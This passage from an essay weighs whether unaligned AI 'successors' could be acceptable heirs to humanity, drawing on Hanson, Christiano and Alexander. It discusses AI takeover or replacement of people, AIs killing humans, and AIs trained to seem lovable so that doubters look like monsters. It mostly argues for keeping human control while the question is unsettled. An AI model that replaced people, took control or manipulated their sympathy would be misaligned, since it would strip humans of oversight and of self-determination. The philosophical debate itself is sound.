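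Hanson replies that this reasoning isn't specific to AI, because natural selection and culture will change our biological descendants as well. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, nobody can predict what those descendants will want, and there will be far more of them than of us. By the same logic, they would live without joy and kill anyone weaker. Hanson concludes that the argument proves too much, since it would require us to prevent any large, changed population from ever existing, and almost nobody believes we should. He particularly doubts that joy is rare, that training gives no evidence of later behaviour, and that people can influence AI only at the start. There might instead be a long period in which people react to what AIs do and reward the ones they like.

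One reply is that AI may change much faster than our descendants would. Hanson answers that human culture also changes quickly, and that clock time matters less than how much the important creatures experience during the change. But people alive today are surely among those creatures. If AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, they could live through a century of cultural change in about five weeks. That might feel gradual to them, but it would leave people and their parliaments almost no time to debate the changes or object to them.

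Another reply is that AI could differ from us much more than our descendants will. Every human culture has consisted of people with similar brains who were once helpless children, and this probably limits how much their values can change. Hanson thinks this difference between AI and our descendants is much smaller, because culture makes people very pliable. History partly supports him, since ordinary people have approved of slavery and human sacrifice. But those people also loved their friends and grieved for their dead. An AI need not have any such feelings, although one that learned from human writing may have more of them than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

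In the best reply, a commenter on Hanson's essay compares a good future to a working engine. Most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can change the design and keep the engine running. Similarly, beings who value fun and joy can deliberately create others who do. On this view, the danger is undirected change in values, whether in machines or in humans.

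This answers the charge of proving too much, but Hanson still has a point. Much of the change in human values was undirected. Nobody decided that farming or factory work should alter what people cared about, so a consistent critic should worry about human drift too. AI developers also direct their changes to some extent, because they choose the training data and test the results, so what matters is how well they understand the effects of those choices. The third sense in which values can survive, through changes that people would endorse, applies to both children and machines. But parents have decades to live and argue with their children, and nobody has yet had that long with any AI.

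Hanson's objection also doesn't address the fear that AI will kill us. Our grandchildren will inherit the world after we have died in the ordinary way, and a person who would happily leave everything to strange descendants can still object to being killed by them.

### Which successors would be worth having

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which unfamiliar minds, if any, would make good heirs. He defined a good successor as an AI to which he would rather give control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a future under a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as one with aligned AI. Aligned AI meets this standard automatically, so the open question is whether any unaligned AI does.

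Christiano guessed that flourishing AIs with their own aims might recover about 25% of the value people would lose by failing at alignment, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or to more than 90%. He saw building such AIs as a possible second-best plan, but thought alignment was much better.

Christiano also criticised the idea that people should be happy for AI descendants whatever they choose to do. This idea comes from comparing AI with children, and he thought a comparison with companies was just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of its own strange version of profit is no less realistic than automated children spreading through space and making their own kind of art. He did not think either picture was accurate or could settle the matter.

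Sympathy can also mislead. Developers can train a system to seem lovable, and he feared that the automated PepsiCo would be better at seeming human than humans are, so that anyone who doubted it would look like a monster. People could also make the opposite mistake and mistreat AIs that deserve compassion. He wanted people to study what a system is actually like before deciding how to treat it. This has become more urgent since he wrote, because language models learned to talk about feelings from people who had them.

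In a 2024 essay, Alexander wrote that he would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of individuals rather than one merged mind, and to have something like art, philosophy and curiosity. He did not expect all of these to appear by default. Almost any ambitious AI would study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and intense optimisation for some other purpose could remove it.

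A hedonist would object to the last two conditions, because if the minds are full of joy, it should not matter whether the joy comes from symphonies or whether there are a billion minds or one. But anyone who accepts Frankena's longer list of terminal goods has reason to want more than joy. Yudkowsky's reply to cosmopolitans also applies here, since Alexander's conditions are human standards for judging other minds.

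Alexander added that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. He imagined an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. Even if the aliens were conscious, creative and more advanced than we are, he thought people should defend themselves if they could. He did not consider this mere prejudice in favour of humans, any more than it was racist of Native Americans to resist colonists who wanted to wipe them out.

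That condition brings the two proposals closer together. AIs that respected people's lives, liberty and property would already share an important part of human morality, even if their other aims were strange. Alexander thought that creating successors people could be proud of would take the same work as creating AI they could trust with decisions about humanity's future.

### Disagreements about facts and about loss

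Much of Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is about facts, and would disappear if all three knew everything about the AI in question. They disagree about how much training shapes an AI's later desires, how common joy is among possible minds, and how long people will be able to correct AI. Researchers can partly study the first and third questions with existing models.

Whether a machine is conscious looks like a question of fact, but there is no accepted test for it, so people might have to decide about successors without the most important piece of information. If they gave way to machines that felt nothing, there might be nobody left whose life mattered, and nobody to notice the mistake. Keeping control of machines that did feel could cause terrible suffering, but people would still be there to learn about it and stop. This favours keeping control while the question is open, as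 long as people treat the machines with care.

People could agree on all the facts and still disagree about self-determination. Two people could both be certain that an AI would end war, cure cancer and never abuse its position. One might welcome it and the other might say that humanity had lost control of its own history, and no experiment could show that either was mistaken.

For now, this disagreement has little effect on what anyone should do, because Alexander would give control only to an AI that people had determined to be fully aligned, and no existing test can establish that. He and Burnham can therefore both oppose a handover today. They would disagree about one only if researchers learned how to build a fully aligned AI and prove that it was aligned.

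Some cases are hard because people disagree about who "we" are. Imagine a country where conscious AIs with unusual aims have equal rights and win most elections fairly, and nobody has used force. Many of the citizens began life as biological humans, uploaded themselves, and after a few decades stopped calling themselves human. Hanson might see ordinary descendants with unfamiliar habits. Teslo might ask when the rest of humanity agreed to this. The uploads could reply that they were the rest of humanity and had agreed at every step.
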